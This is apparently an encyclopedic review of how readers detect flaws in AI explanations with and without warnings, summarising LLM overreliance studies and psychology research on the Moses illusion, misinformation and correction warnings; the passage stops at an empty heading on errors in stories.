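# Forewarned and spontaneous detection of flaws in AI explanations

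## What is the difference between being warned of a flaw and noticing it unprompted?

An AI explanation is text or a display in which an AI system explains a subject, justifies its answer, or shows what its output depends on. Examples include a chatbot's account of how vaccines work, a worked solution to an algebra problem, and a chart of the factors behind a credit score. Some of these explanations are wrong, and readers are not always warned. For example, a teacher might give one student an explanation and say that it contains a mistake, while another student reads the same text to finish her homework without any warning. The two students do not have the same chance of catching the error, so researchers can't use an experiment on people who were warned to estimate how often people notice errors unprompted.

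Spontaneous noticing means detecting a flaw while using an explanation for another purpose, when nobody has mentioned errors or asked the reader to judge accuracy. Forewarning means telling people, before or while they read, that errors are possible or present. Directed search means asking them to find or report errors.

### What can be wrong, and why researchers plant it

Much of the recent evidence concerns large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. An LLM usually answers a question with some supporting details. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) call these details the explanation.

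The simplest flaw is a false fact. For example, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, had a chatbot give travellers wrong admission prices. An explanation can also start from correct facts but contain a faulty step. Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, used solutions to school maths problems in which one step had an error, such as a wrong operation or an incorrect unit conversion. Readers can spot a contradiction without outside knowledge. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, one answer was that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but it gave Brazil's population as 213 million and the continent's as 430 million, which is about half.

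Text can be true and consistent and still fail to meet the user's requirements. *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng et al., 2026) tested recommendations with this flaw, though these are strictly advice rather than explanations. For example, a user needs a smart lock installed within a week, and the assistant recommends one that takes two weeks to arrive.

Last, an explanation may misstate what the model relied on, as when a tutor attributes a definition to the course textbook but did not use the textbook. Supporting details are reasons to accept an answer and need not reflect how the model reached it. Yet nine of the 16 people whom Kim and colleagues observed using ChatGPT took its responses as a somewhat faithful account of how it reached its answers. Readers cannot detect this flaw by reading carefully, because testing for it requires access to the model's internals.

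AI explanations can contain errors that nobody planted. In *Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?* (2025), a study of LLM feedback on statistics exams, 167 of 2,389 pieces of feedback (7%) contained an error, in some cases a plainly wrong explanation of a statistical concept. Researchers still tend to use planted flaws, which are errors inserted deliberately so that their location is known. At a rate of 7%, someone who read ten explanations would on average meet fewer than one error, and different people would meet different ones. Planting errors avoids both problems and lets researchers control the type of error. Zhou and colleagues, for example, covered nine types, with 50 examples of each.

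The result then depends a good deal on the choice of flaw. In a pilot, Zheng and colleagues showed 21 people one response with a factual error and one that breached a requirement. Six identified the breach and one identified the factual error. The main experiment therefore used only breaches, because too few people might have detected factual errors to allow a comparison between groups.

### Five levels of prompting

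Suppose an AI statistics tutor produces this explanation:

> A trial of a new fertiliser gives a p-value of 0.03. The null hypothesis is that the fertiliser makes no difference to the crop. The p-value is the probability that the null hypothesis is true, so there is a 3% chance that the fertiliser does nothing. Because 0.03 is below the usual cut-off of 0.05, the researchers reject the null hypothesis.

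The third sentence is the planted flaw. A p-value is the probability of getting data at least as extreme as those observed *if* the null hypothesis is true, not the probability that the null hypothesis is true. If nine in ten fertilisers that reach a trial are useless, far more than 3% of the trials with p = 0.03 will have tested a useless one.

Researchers can hand out this text with five different instructions:

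1. No request to judge. "Read the tutor's explanation, then answer the four practice questions."
2. A request to judge, with no mention of errors. "Read the tutor's explanation, then rate its accuracy from 1 (completely inaccurate) to 5 (completely accurate)."
3. A statement that errors are possible. "The tutor's explanations may contain inaccurate information. Read the explanation, then answer the four practice questions."
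4. A request to find or report errors. "Read the tutor's explanation. If you find an error, press the report button and write down what is wrong."
5. Information about the kind, number or place of the errors. "This explanation contains one error, in its definition of the p-value. Find it and correct it."

Spontaneous noticing can happen only at level 1. Level 3 is forewarning, and levels 4 and 5 are directed search. Level 2 is hard to classify because a question about accuracy gives people a reason to think about errors even though nobody has mentioned any. At level 1, the researchers have to infer detection from behaviour, by checking whether the student gets a practice question on p-values right or goes back and queries the definition.

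Liu and colleagues' experiment comes close to level 1. Its 77 participants ranked survival equipment, summarised a scientific article and planned a trip with a chatbot's help. The reported instructions were only to do the tasks with the LLM and to take them seriously. The researchers planted 11 errors for the article summary and 20 for the trip, then counted how many appeared in participants' own work, which did not measure false alarms. The flaws were mainly in rankings, summaries and advice rather than explanations, though in two of the tasks the chatbot would give a false justification if asked.

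Zheng and colleagues ran their study at level 2. They told 180 participants to evaluate each recommendation against a list of requirements, without using the word "error" in the instructions. Two of every three responses contained a deliberate violation of a requirement.

*Fakes of Varying Shades* (Nahar, Seo and colleagues, 2024) compared levels 2 and 3. All 419 participants rated the accuracy of 18 LLM answers, 12 of them flawed, and about half also saw the notice "The responses may contain inaccurate information about people, places, or facts". The answers were short and had no separate explanation. Participants rated them on a five-point scale instead of flagging them, so the study yields no false alarm rate. Because both groups had to rate accuracy, the comparison shows what a warning adds for people who are already judging, but not what it would do for someone who is only reading. From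 the second item on, all participants also knew that they would be asked about accuracy.

The researchers modelled their notice on ChatGPT's. A permanent notice of this kind in a product, such as "ChatGPT can make mistakes", is a standing disclaimer. Its wording puts it at level 3, although a user who has seen it hundreds of times may no longer read it.

The p-value example has a real counterpart at level 4. In *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?*, Li, Song and colleagues (2025) studied 177 learners using a chatbot that made factual errors. According to Stevens News' *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (2025), the subject was introductory statistics and the researchers had programmed the errors in. The learners had a textbook, search engines, a report button under every response, instructions to report any issue and a small bonus for doing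 so. Their chance of successfully reporting an error was about 15%.

Zhou and colleagues also worked at level 4, asking 125 undergraduates whether each of ten solutions was correct and, if not, which step was wrong. With solutions in plain text, participants identified the faulty step with 66% accuracy. This result is far from the learners' despite the similar instructions, which is understandable because the undergraduates were only checking school arithmetic, while the learners were trying to master a subject that many of them did not know. A level of prompting specifies what people have been told about errors, but not how difficult the flaw is to find or what else the task demands, so a comparison between levels isolates the effect of prompting only when those stay the same.

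### Hits, false alarms and prevalence

Suppose a student reads 40 of the tutor's explanations, 10 of them flawed, and flags those she thinks are wrong. She does this once without a warning, and again after a warning, with new explanations of the same difficulty.

| | No warning | After a warning |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed explanations flagged (of 10) | 6 | 8 |
| Sound explanations flagged (of 30) | 3 | 9 |
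| Hit rate | 60% | 80% |
| False alarm rate | 10% | 30% |
| Discernment | 50 points | 50 points |

The hit rate is the share of flawed items that a person flags as flawed, and the false alarm rate is the share of sound items that she flags. Discernment is how well she tells the two apart, measured here as the hit rate minus the false alarm rate. Prevalence, the share of items that are flawed, is 25% in both rounds. After the warning, the student catches two more errors, but only because she has become readier to flag items in general. Researchers who reported only hit rates would call the warning a success. Nahar and colleagues recognized this risk, noting that a warning might produce blind skepticism.

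Prevalence can distort a score badly. In the experiment by Zhou and colleagues, nine of every ten solutions were flawed, and the headline measure was the share of solutions that people classified correctly: 73.5% with plain text and 85.6% with the best interactive display. Someone who pressed "incorrect" ten times without reading a word would have scored 90%. (The researchers also asked for the faulty step, which guards against this.)

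A different problem arises when errors are rare. If the student without a warning read 1,000 explanations and 7% had errors, as in the exam feedback, she would flag 42 of the 70 flawed ones and 93 of the 930 sound ones. Her discernment would be the same as before, but about two thirds of her flags would be wrong.

### Doubting, checking and relying

All of this assumes a clear definition of a flag. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, a June review by Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), covers people who use an organisation's AI system to get something done, such as a customer who asks a service chatbot about a reservation. It separates three things that studies often treat as one. Skepticism, or doubt, is recognising that a response may be inaccurate or may need verification. Verification is checking the response against at least one other source, and a person may attempt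 this and still miss the error. Reliance is whether the response affects the person's decision.

Of the 18 studies the review tabulates, all examine reliance, six examine verification, two examine skepticism, and none examines all three. So when a source link, for example, reduces reliance on wrong answers, it is often an assumption that readers became skeptical and checked the answer. Blanchard and colleagues also distinguish doubt that starts from the response, because it looks implausible or contradicts itself, from doubt that starts from the category of content, as when a reader knows that LLMs tend to get citations wrong. No study they found varied the category of content, so the second source of doubt remains a conjecture. General warnings had weak and mixed effects in the studies they reviewed. Descriptions of where a particular system tends to fail, which are close to level 5 prompting,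 looked more promising, but the evidence is limited.

People who doubt an AI's output often rely on it anyway. At the end of their experiment, Zheng and colleagues explained each planted breach and asked participants whether they had noticed it, had suspected a problem, or had noticed nothing. Those who had only suspected a problem had left the flawed paragraph unchanged 90% of the time, compared with 92% for those who had noticed nothing. Even participants who said they had noticed the specific breach left it in place in 24% of cases. Similarly, in Liu and colleagues' logs, some users paused, typed and deleted before asking the chatbot a question, then adopted its wrong ranking anyway.

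People can check an AI's answer without doubting it. Kim and colleagues gave 308 people hard factual questions, each with an AI answer. Half of the answers were wrong, and some came with an explanation. Participants rated how well each response justified its answer and heard nothing about errors beforehand, so the study is at level 2. When an answer came with sources but no explanation, people opened the sources for 28.2% of right answers and 27.9% of wrong ones. Forty-five participants clicked every time they had the chance and 189 never did, which looks more like habit than suspicion. When the AI's answer was wrong, people who opened a source still ended up with the wrong answer 63% of the time.

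People also reject output without having found anything wrong with it. In the experiment by Zheng and colleagues, many requests for changes expressed a personal preference unrelated to the breach. The reverse case, relying on output without an effective check, is more familiar. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, cite lawyers who unknowingly filed a brief containing six cases that an LLM had made up. This is over-reliance, acting on AI output that is wrong, and they stress that it is a behaviour and not an attitude. They also caution that it is hard to measure from agreement alone, because a person who agrees with an AI answer may have believed it beforehand. Some researchers therefore collect people's own answers first and count how often they switch.

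"Detection" can therefore refer to a feeling of doubt, a successful check or a changed decision, and the detection rate depends heavily on which is measured. In the experiment by Zheng and colleagues, half of the participants went straight to the recommendation, and the other half first answered the assistant's questions about their preferences. People in the first group later said that they had noticed or suspected a problem in 73% of the flawed responses, but the researchers had already pointed the problem out, so hindsight may have raised this figure. They asked for a change to the flawed paragraph in 43% of cases and named the breach in writing in 38%. The false-alarm rate varies even more with the measure used. People declined to accept 39% of the sound responses as they stood, but claimed a nonexistent breach in only about 1% of all trials.

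The detection gap is the detection rate when people are told to look for flaws minus the rate at which they notice the same flaws unprompted. Both rates must use the same measure of detection. In one group, counting people who suspected a breach instead of people who named one changed the detection rate by 35 points, even though the instructions stayed the same.

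## Do people check what they read when nobody asks them to?

Psychologists were planting flaws in texts decades before ChatGPT existed. Participants read stories, essays and trivia questions written by people, so the detection rates don't transfer directly to AI explanations. But these experiments are still the best guide to how someone can understand a sentence, know the fact that contradicts it, and fail to notice the conflict.

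### Contradictions planted in texts

Markman (1979), in *Realizing That You Don't Understand*, tested whether schoolchildren notice when a text contradicts itself. They missed even obvious inconsistencies, although they remembered the text well. Her first study gave no warning, so it was at level 1 or 2. In later studies she had children repeat the two inconsistent sentences, to make sure they had both in mind at once, and warned them that there was a problem (level 3). She concluded that to notice an inconsistency, a child has to store both statements, draw any inference that connects them, hold the results in working memory and compare them. Third to sixth graders could do all of this but didn't do it spontaneously.

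Children may notice inconsistencies that they don't report. Zabrucky and Ratner (1986), in *Children's Comprehension Monitoring and Recall of Inconsistent Stories*, filmed third and sixth graders reading stories one sentence at a time. Both age groups slowed down at the inconsistencies, but the sixth graders were more likely to look back at them and to mention them afterwards. Whether the younger children appear to have noticed the inconsistencies therefore depends on whether researchers measure reading speed or verbal reports.

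Adults do badly too. *The illusion of knowing* (Glenberg, Wilkinson and Epstein, 1982) describes a preliminary study in which 24 people read a 1,600-word introduction to size constancy, a topic in the psychology of perception. They rated how well they understood three highlighted passages, the last of which contradicted something the earlier text implied. The experimenters didn't mention contradictions or ask about accuracy, so this study is level 1. Among the readers, 92% were fairly or very certain that they had understood the contradictory passage.

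Readers may have been embarrassed to admit confusion, so in a second study the researchers told them that some versions of the text were hard to understand, and interviewed them at the end. 95% were confident about the contradictory passage, and no one said in the interview that they had spotted the contradiction. Some could hardly have spotted it, since only 63% and 47% felt they had understood the two earlier passages. The researchers were interested in the combination of missing the contradiction and feeling sure of having understood, which they called the illusion of knowing.

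For the main experiment, Glenberg and colleagues moved to level 4. They told 94 students that the texts could contain contradictions and asked them to search for these, write down the numbers of the two contradictory sentences and explain the contradiction. An experimenter first went through a practice text with them and pointed out its contradictions. Each student then read three texts. Two were flawed, and the contradictory sentences were always the last two. In one text, for example, a sentence on opinion polls reported frequent fluctuations in voters' preferences, and the next sentence explained "this stability".

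| | Hit rate, flaw worded as already known | Hit rate, flaw worded as new | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One paragraph | 89% | 68% | 17% |
| Three paragraphs | 64% | 38% | 30% |

The wording mattered because "this stability" refers back to the previous sentence, where the reader finds the opposite. When the same text ended by concluding that voters' disaffection was "thus stabilizing political opinions", the stability was new information, which readers could add to what they knew without looking back. Extra paragraphs also made detection worse, probably because they gave readers more places to attach the last sentence. Longer texts also contain more sentences that readers can wrongly flag, so the researchers counted false alarms on the last two sentences alone, which were 15% for one paragraph and 19% for three. With those figures, discernment was about 64 points for one paragraph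 and 32 for three.

We can't call the difference between these hit rates and the preliminary studies, where apparently nobody noticed anything, a detection gap, because the flaws were not the same. Readers of the long text had to draw an inference and check it against a later passage, while the students only had to compare two neighbouring sentences. It is more telling that so many students missed the flaws even when directed to look for them. In the hardest condition, 24 of 47 students missed the contradiction and still rated their understanding 3 or 4 out of 4.

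Glenberg and colleagues suggest that readers assume by default that they understand, and keep reading until they hit a problem, such as an unfamiliar technical term. This takes almost no effort and usually works. It works worst when the subject is new to the reader, which is also when people are most likely to want an explanation.

Readers can also repair a contradiction without realising it. In *Failures to Detect Contradictions in a Text*, Otero and Kintsch (1992) gave people short paragraphs containing contradictory statements, and many failed to notice the contradiction. In a recall test, those who had missed it often remembered only one of the two statements, or neither, or explained the conflict away. Otero and Kintsch attribute this to readers trusting their overall interpretation of the text, or their prior beliefs, too strongly while otherwise reading normally.

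### The Moses illusion

When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, most people answer "two", including people who know that the man with the ark was Noah. Erickson and Mattson documented this "Moses illusion" in 1981. *Moses, money, and multiple-choice* (Speckmann and Unkelbach, 2020) recounts that Erickson and Mattson warned participants that some questions might be faulty and impossible to answer (a level 3 warning). People still answered 52% of the faulty questions, despite knowing the relevant facts. When Erickson and Mattson turned the questions into true-or-false statements with the wrong name at the front, the share of misses fell to 27%. Replacing Moses with Nixon eliminated the illusion.

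Speckmann and Unkelbach made the flaw easier to report. They gave 98 students 40 multiple-choice questions, half of them faulty, and told them to choose "can't say", which was always an option, for any question that could not be answered. This amounts to a request to report errors (level 4), although the students' main job was to answer trivia. The students flagged 39% of the faulty questions and 11% of the sound ones, and answered 49% of the faulty questions as if nothing were wrong.

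People often miss these errors even when they know the facts. In a second experiment, 200 people online answered similar questions and then took a test of the facts behind them ("Which biblical figure took two animals of each kind on the Ark?"). They still fell for the wrong name on 52% of the questions where the test showed they knew the right one. Money helped a little. Students in a third experiment who won 30 cents for each correct response and lost 30 cents for each incorrect one gave 16% fewer Moses-type wrong answers than students who had nothing at stake.

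People who answer a question containing a wrong name seem to miss the error, rather than notice it and politely answer the question the experimenter obviously meant. Kamas, Reder and Ayers (1996), in *Partial matching in the Moses illusion*, review earlier experiments by Reder and Kusbit that count against the politeness explanation. If people noticed the wrong name and chose to overlook it, they should find it harder to answer the intended question than to report the flaw, but they were faster and more accurate at answering. They didn't skip the name either, since if anything they spent longer on the wrong word when they missed it than when they caught it. Studying the correct facts just beforehand made people quicker to answer but no better at catching flaws.

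Kamas and colleagues argue that people compare a question with memory only partially, and accept it once enough of it fits. Moses is a biblical figure, like Noah, and the rest of the question comes from Noah's story, whereas Nixon has no place in that story. Printing the critical name in capitals had a limited effect. People overlooked 25% of the faulty names in capitals and 34% of those in ordinary type, but the capitals also made them more likely to reject sound questions.

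One experiment by Kamas and colleagues tested whether people detect flaws better when they have nothing else to do. All 52 students whose data they analysed were at level 4. Half answered the questions and were to say "can't say" to faulty ones, while the other half only pressed a button to classify each question as distorted or normal. The hit rate was 40% for those who answered and 62% for those who only searched, with false alarm rates of 5% and 11%, so discernment was 35 and 51 points. Using a different measure of sensitivity, however, Kamas and colleagues found no reliable difference between the groups, only that those who just searched were readier to call questions distorted. The response options also complicate the comparison, because students who had to answer could say "don't know", and did so for 19% of the faulty questions. The share of faulty questions treated as normal was almost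 identical in the two groups, at 37% and 38%.

Barton and Sanford came closer to level 1 in 1993, when they asked where the survivors of a crash should be buried as part of a short questionnaire about social issues. Büttner (2002), in *Moses and the Ark*, lists the results without the instructions, but nothing in this setting suggests that people were asked to look for errors. Depending on the phrasing, 26% to 46% of people noticed the problem when the question was about a plane crash, and 73% to 93% when it was about a bicycle crash. Both versions wrongly assume that survivors are buried, but burial fits the idea of a plane crash so well that readers seem not to examine the word "survivors" closely. Büttner gives no false alarm rate for this question.

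The position of a flaw in the sentence also matters. Kamas and colleagues cite work by Baker and Wagner in which readers overlooked false information more often when the sentence presented it as already known. Glenberg and colleagues' results would suggest the opposite, probably because the two teams planted different flaws. A phrase that refers back to the previous sentence helps readers notice a contradiction with that sentence, but not a conflict with general knowledge, and readers tend to pass over whatever the writer takes for granted. Suppose the statistics tutor had written "Because the p-value is the probability that the null hypothesis is true, a low value is grounds for rejecting it". Baker and Wagner's results suggest that the false definition would be harder to catch there than in a sentence of its own.

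### Do people believe first and check later?

These failures could mean that people don't check at all unless they make an effort, or that they check automatically but crudely. Psychologists have argued about this for decades, and the debate has its roots in philosophy. Descartes thought that people can understand an idea while withholding judgment on it, whereas Spinoza thought that they accept an idea in understanding it and need a further step to reject it.

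Gilbert, Krull and Malone (1990), in *Unbelieving the Unbelievable*, reasoned that if Spinoza was right, an interruption at the right moment should leave people believing false statements, without making them doubt true ones. They told 35 students that they would be learning words of the Hopi language. The procedure ran as follows:

1. A statement such as "A twyrin is a doctor" appeared on a screen for eight seconds. The Hopi words were in fact nonsense.
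2. After a pause, the word "true" or "false" appeared for three seconds. On some trials neither did.
3. On a few trials a tone sounded while that word was on the screen, and the student had to press a button as fast as possible.
4. At the end, the students answered questions such as "Is a twyrin a doctor?"

Students correctly identified true statements about as often with the interruption (58%) as without it (55%). They correctly identified false statements 35% of the time with the interruption, compared with 55% without it. They also mistook false statements for true ones more often when interrupted, 33% of the time instead of 21%, though this increase fell just short of statistical significance. Each student saw only two interrupted false statements, so the percentages are based on little data per person.

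In *You can't not believe everything you read*, Gilbert, Tafarodi and Malone (1993) found a similar effect in people reading crime reports. The readers knew from the colour of the ink which sentences were false. Those who had to do a second task while reading later believed some of the false sentences were true, and the false information also influenced the prison terms they recommended.

Participants didn't have to detect a flaw in either experiment. The researchers told them which statements were false, the most explicit form of level 5, and then tested whether they remembered. Participants also knew nothing about twyrins, so they couldn't use prior knowledge to reject the statements about them.

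Richter, Schroeder and Wöhrmann (2008) took up this second point in *You don't have to believe everything you read*, repeating the procedure with 36 students and real statements. People have firm knowledge about some of these statements, such as the false claim "Soft soap is edible", but most people can only guess about others, such as "Tooth paste contains sulfur". The table shows how often participants in the two experiments correctly identified false statements.

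| False statements | No interruption | Interruption |
|---|---|---|
| Invented words (Gilbert and colleagues) | 55% | 35% |
| Real facts, weak knowledge (Richter and colleagues) | 55% | 45% |
| Real facts, firm knowledge (Richter and colleagues) | 83% | 79% |

Gilbert's effect appeared again when people's knowledge was weak. The interruption had no reliable effect on people with firm knowledge, although their four-point drop was close to statistically significant.

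A further experiment dropped the "true" and "false" labels and compared two goals. Of 38 students, some had to remember the statements and others had to remember whether the statements were true, again with interruptions. All the statements concerned things people know firmly, and half were false. In a later test of truth, the goal made no difference, and accuracy was 82% with or without interruptions. Richter and colleagues conceded that students told only to remember the statements might still have been checking them on purpose.

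Their third experiment therefore asked participants to judge spelling rather than truth. Three-word German statements appeared one word at a time until the display stopped and a tone signaled participants to judge whether the word on the screen was spelled correctly. The 32 participants heard nothing about false statements, so this is level 1. In the critical statements, the display stopped at the last word, which determined whether the statement was true or false. If people reject false statements automatically, they should be slower to press "yes" for a correctly spelled word after a false statement. Participants did take longer, averaging 893 milliseconds to say "yes" after a false statement and 744 after a true one. For "no" answers, the delay was only 46 milliseconds.

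This is good evidence that people check involuntarily, but not that they notice errors. A delay averaged over many statements gives no hit rate or false alarm rate, and the participants may not have been aware of any clash. The task may also have made them more critical than people reading for information, because judging spelling means deciding whether something is correct.

The two camps' results are compatible if the automatic check depends on knowledge, since Gilbert's participants had none to use and Richter's had plenty. Involuntary checking is harder to reconcile with the Moses illusion, where people have the knowledge and still miss the flaw. This is probably partly because edible soap is a large error, while Moses is close to the right name. People may also register a clash without becoming aware of it, as with the third graders who slowed down but reported less. In an experiment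 described in *Text validation*, readers who had to judge whether sentences were consistent with the preceding text, a level 2 task, overlooked almost half of the inconsistencies. When the researchers turned the same sentences into direct questions, readers did as well on the inconsistent ones as on the consistent ones. They had the information, but a passive check had not reliably brought the conflict to their attention.

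According to communication researcher Timothy Levine's truth-default theory, people presume that others are honest and consider deception only when something triggers suspicion. This is a presumption about the speaker, whereas Gilbert's initial belief is a step in understanding a sentence. The theory also implies that the usual lie-detection experiment supplies a trigger that is missing in ordinary conversation, because researchers ask participants whether someone is lying. Blanchard and colleagues report that people relatively rarely make spontaneous judgments of truthfulness in cooperative communication without an active trigger, but they consider it an open question how readily people accept unverified output from an organisation's AI system. An AI explanation can also be wrong without anyone lying, and a reader may notice an arithmetic error without ever doubting the tutor's good faith.

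### When spontaneous noticing is likely

To notice a flaw, a reader first needs relevant knowledge. A student who has never learned what a p-value is knows nothing that conflicts with the tutor's false definition, and is in much the same position as Gilbert's participants reading about twyrins. Noticing a contradiction within the text requires less outside knowledge, but the reader must have understood and remembered the earlier statement.

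Readers must then compare what they know with the flawed statement. Richter and colleagues expect automatic checks to use only what is already in working memory or comes to mind easily, which would explain why these checks are unlikely to catch a contradiction several paragraphs away. The comparison also has to involve the feature that is wrong. This makes plausible errors harder to catch, since a wrong term from the right topic, like the wrong biblical figure in the Moses illusion, matches the correct one in nearly every other way. Expectations also seem to matter. Bottoms, Eslick and Marsh (2010), in *Memory and the Moses illusion*, found that people caught more of these errors when the errors were more common.

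The case for the last condition, a goal that makes accuracy matter, is weaker. Payment had a small effect on the Moses illusion. The goal of remembering truth had no effect in Richter and colleagues' experiment, but that experiment had only slightly more than a 50% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect and covered only facts that people knew well. In these experiments the goal came from an instruction or a payment, whereas at level 1 it has to be the reader's own, such as needing the right dose or the right train. The best evidence for this condition is a 1997 Dutch experiment by van Jaarsveld, Dijkstra and Hermans, which Büttner includes in her table. People asked to decide whether questions were accurately phrased, a level 2 task, missed 33% of the flaws when the instructions gave speed and accuracy equal weight, and 18% when the instructions stressed accuracy.

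## What do warnings do in misinformation research?

Readers often don't use knowledge that would expose a flaw, so an obvious remedy is to warn them beforehand that something may be wrong. Psychologists have tested such warnings since the early 1980s, on false details about crimes, withdrawn news reports, errors in short stories and fake videos. None of this material is an AI explanation. People wrote the texts, and the videos are deepfakes, in which AI makes someone appear to say or do something they didn't. Most of the experiments measure what people later remember or believe rather than what they flag, so they give no hit rate or false alarm rate.

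### False details about a crime

*Planting misinformation in the human mind* (Loftus, 2005) describes the standard eyewitness experiment. People watch slides or a film of an event, read something about it that contains false details, and then take a memory test on what they saw. Many report the false details as things they saw themselves, which researchers call the misinformation effect. In one experiment, a thief hurt a girl's neck in the original event but her arm in the later account, and participants remembered false details like this one as part of the event about 47% of the time.

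According to Blank and Launay's *How to protect eyewitness memory against the misinformation effect* (2014), Greene, Flynn and Loftus were probably the first to test a warning against this effect, in 1982. Their participants read a crime report with four false details. The researchers told some of them that the police cadet who wrote it was inexperienced and that parts of it might be inaccurate, which is a level 3 warning. They gave this warning either before or after participants read the report. The early warning weakened the misinformation effect but didn't eliminate it, and the late warning had no effect.

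According to *Discrepancy detection and vulnerability to misleading postevent information* (Tousignant, Hall and Loftus, 1986), Greene and colleagues also found that readers who had the early warning read more slowly. Greene's team thought these readers were using the extra time to check the report against their memory. Tousignant and colleagues then tested whether slow reading also helps people who have had no warning.

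In one of their experiments, 120 students watched 24 slides of a man stealing a woman's wallet. They then read a 15-sentence account of the theft, which they believed a graduate student had written, and evaluated its style. The account's one false detail was that the victim's friend had black hair, when her hair on the slides was red. Nobody mentioned errors or asked the students to judge accuracy, so they read at level 1. Afterwards, an experimenter asked whether they had noticed any discrepancies. About 7% mentioned the hair (12% of the 60 slower readers and one of the 60 faster readers). The experimenter recorded only whether people mentioned the hair, so there is no false alarm rate.

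Some of the students must have forgotten the hair colour, but forgetting alone can't explain such a low figure. In an earlier experiment with the same slides, 26% of the students who had read no false details chose the wrong colour when given two options. If those who had forgotten guessed and were right half the time, then about half of the students still remembered the colour.

Slow readers might simply be more careful people, so the next experiment assigned the reading speed. Half of the 90 students were told to read slowly and half to read as quickly as they could. In their answers, 11% of the slow group mentioned the false hair colour, compared with none of the fast group. Reading slowly therefore does help people notice errors, although nearly nine in ten of the slow readers still missed this one. A warning presumably does more than slow people down, because it also tells them to look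 for errors.

Loftus summarises this work with the principle of "discrepancy detection", which holds that false information is more likely to change what people remember if they don't immediately notice that it conflicts with their memory. On this view, an early warning works by making people scrutinise the text, while a late one comes after their memory has already changed. Higham and colleagues (2017) likewise say that early warnings are very effective and that the evidence on late ones is mixed.

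### Warnings that come after reading

Late warnings worked better than Greene's result suggested. Blank and Launay combined 25 papers in which the warning came after the false details and immediately before the memory test. Comparing these late warnings with forewarnings helps explain how forewarning works. People warned early may read more carefully, search their memory more carefully at the test, or both, while people warned late can only search their memory more carefully.

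| | No warning | Late warning |
|---|---|---|
| Remembered the true detail, after reading a false one | 51.5% | 63.3% |
| Remembered the true detail, no false one read | 74.7% | 71.4% |
| Accepted the false detail, after reading it | 42.3% | 28.5% |
| Accepted the false detail, without having read it | 17.7% | 19.5% |

Reading a false detail reduced correct answers by about 23 percentage points without a warning and by about 8 points with a late warning. Blank and Launay's main measure is the odds of a correct answer without misinformation divided by the odds with it. If 80% of people answer correctly without misinformation (odds of 4 to 1) and 60% do so with it (1.5 to 1), the ratio is 2.67. A ratio of 1 would mean that the misinformation had no effect. Late warnings reduced the average ratio from 3.40 to 1.47, or 43% of its former size.

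So people can resist a false detail without having noticed it while reading, which complicates the usual interpretation of early warnings. If forewarned readers later make fewer mistakes, this may be partly because they favor what they saw over what they read when they take the memory test. To find out whether readers spotted the flaw, a researcher has to ask them or observe them as they read.

People given late warnings also did 3.3 points worse on details that nobody had misled them about, a drop small enough to be due to chance. This is the closest these studies come to measuring a false alarm rate. But the accounts often left these details out or mentioned them only vaguely, for example by calling a hammer "a tool", so the small drop is not good evidence that warned people still trust the true statements they read.

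Blank and Launay also sorted the warnings by how much they revealed. In seven papers the warning was that the account might contain errors, in thirteen that it did, and in two the warning identified the false detail (level 5). The effects of these three kinds of warning did not differ reliably, but with so few studies at level 5, a real difference could easily have gone undetected. In three papers the researchers explained why they had planted the errors, much as in a debriefing, and the misinformation effect disappeared, though this result was weaker under a stricter statistical analysis.

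A warning given after people read false details may not help if those details were repeated. Loftus describes a 2003 experiment by Eakin, Schreiber and Sergent-Marshall in which participants received a warning immediately after reading the false details. The warning helped when the details were relatively hard to bring to mind, but not when they came to mind easily, which researchers can arrange by presenting them several times. Whether the warning was general or named the false detail made no difference.

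### Using information after learning that it is false

News sources often announce their own errors. Ecker, Lewandowsky and Tang (2010), in *Explicit warnings reduce but do not eliminate the continued influence of misinformation*, gave 125 students 14 short messages about a minibus crash. The fourth message said that the passengers were elderly people returning to their nursing home. For most of the students, the eleventh message said that the passengers were not elderly. Fifteen minutes later, the students answered questions such as why it had been difficult to get the uninjured passengers out of the bus. The researchers counted the answers that relied on the passengers being old, out of a possible 20.

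The experiment had five groups of 25. In one, nobody withdrew the false message. In another, the withdrawal came with a replacement message that the passengers were college hockey players returning from a victory party. Two more groups read a warning before the story. The general warning said that the media sometimes fail to check facts, and asked students to read carefully (level 3). The specific warning explained that people go on relying on information after it is corrected, gave two examples, and asked students not to rely on outdated information. This is closest to level 5, although it describes a mistake readers typically make rather than what is wrong with the text.

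| Version of the story | Average number of answers relying on the false message |
|---|---|
| Never withdrawn | 5.06 |
| Withdrawn, no warning | 4.04 |
| Withdrawn, general warning | 3.36 |
| Withdrawn, specific warning | 2.12 |
| Withdrawn and replaced, no warning | 2.22 |

The specific warning roughly halved the use of the false message compared with a withdrawal alone. The general warning had a smaller effect, which could have been due to chance. That effect was statistically reliable only among students who remembered the withdrawal, and about a quarter of those who had read a withdrawal did not remember it. Ecker and colleagues suggest that students had to become fully aware of the withdrawal before they could connect it with the earlier warning.

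Neither warning made students write less or remember fewer of the other facts, so the warnings didn't simply make them cautious about everything. But the researchers didn't ask whether students had started to doubt the true messages.

In a second experiment, Ecker and colleagues combined the specific warning with the hockey players. The average fell to 1.04, but 17 of the 42 students still used the false message at least once. The researchers asked 17 of the 42 students whether they believed the correction. Those who believed it relied on the false message as often as those who doubted it or weren't sure.

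Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The Continued Influence of AI-Generated Deepfake Videos Despite Transparency Warnings*, found something similar with video. In three experiments with 673 people in total, participants watched a deepfake of someone confessing to a crime or a moral transgression. Some of them first read a warning that the video was a deepfake. This is the most explicit form of level 5, since it identifies the flawed item and leaves nothing to detect. Most participants still relied on the confession when answering questions about the person's guilt, including people who said they believed the warning. Clark and Lewandowsky concede that the framing of the task may have contributed. A person who watches a confession and is then asked about guilt might reasonably assume that they are meant to take the confession into account.

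These experiments concern what happens after people detect an error. Someone who uses a false claim may have noticed the error, just as some people in Zheng and colleagues' study spotted a breach and left it in place.

### Errors in stories

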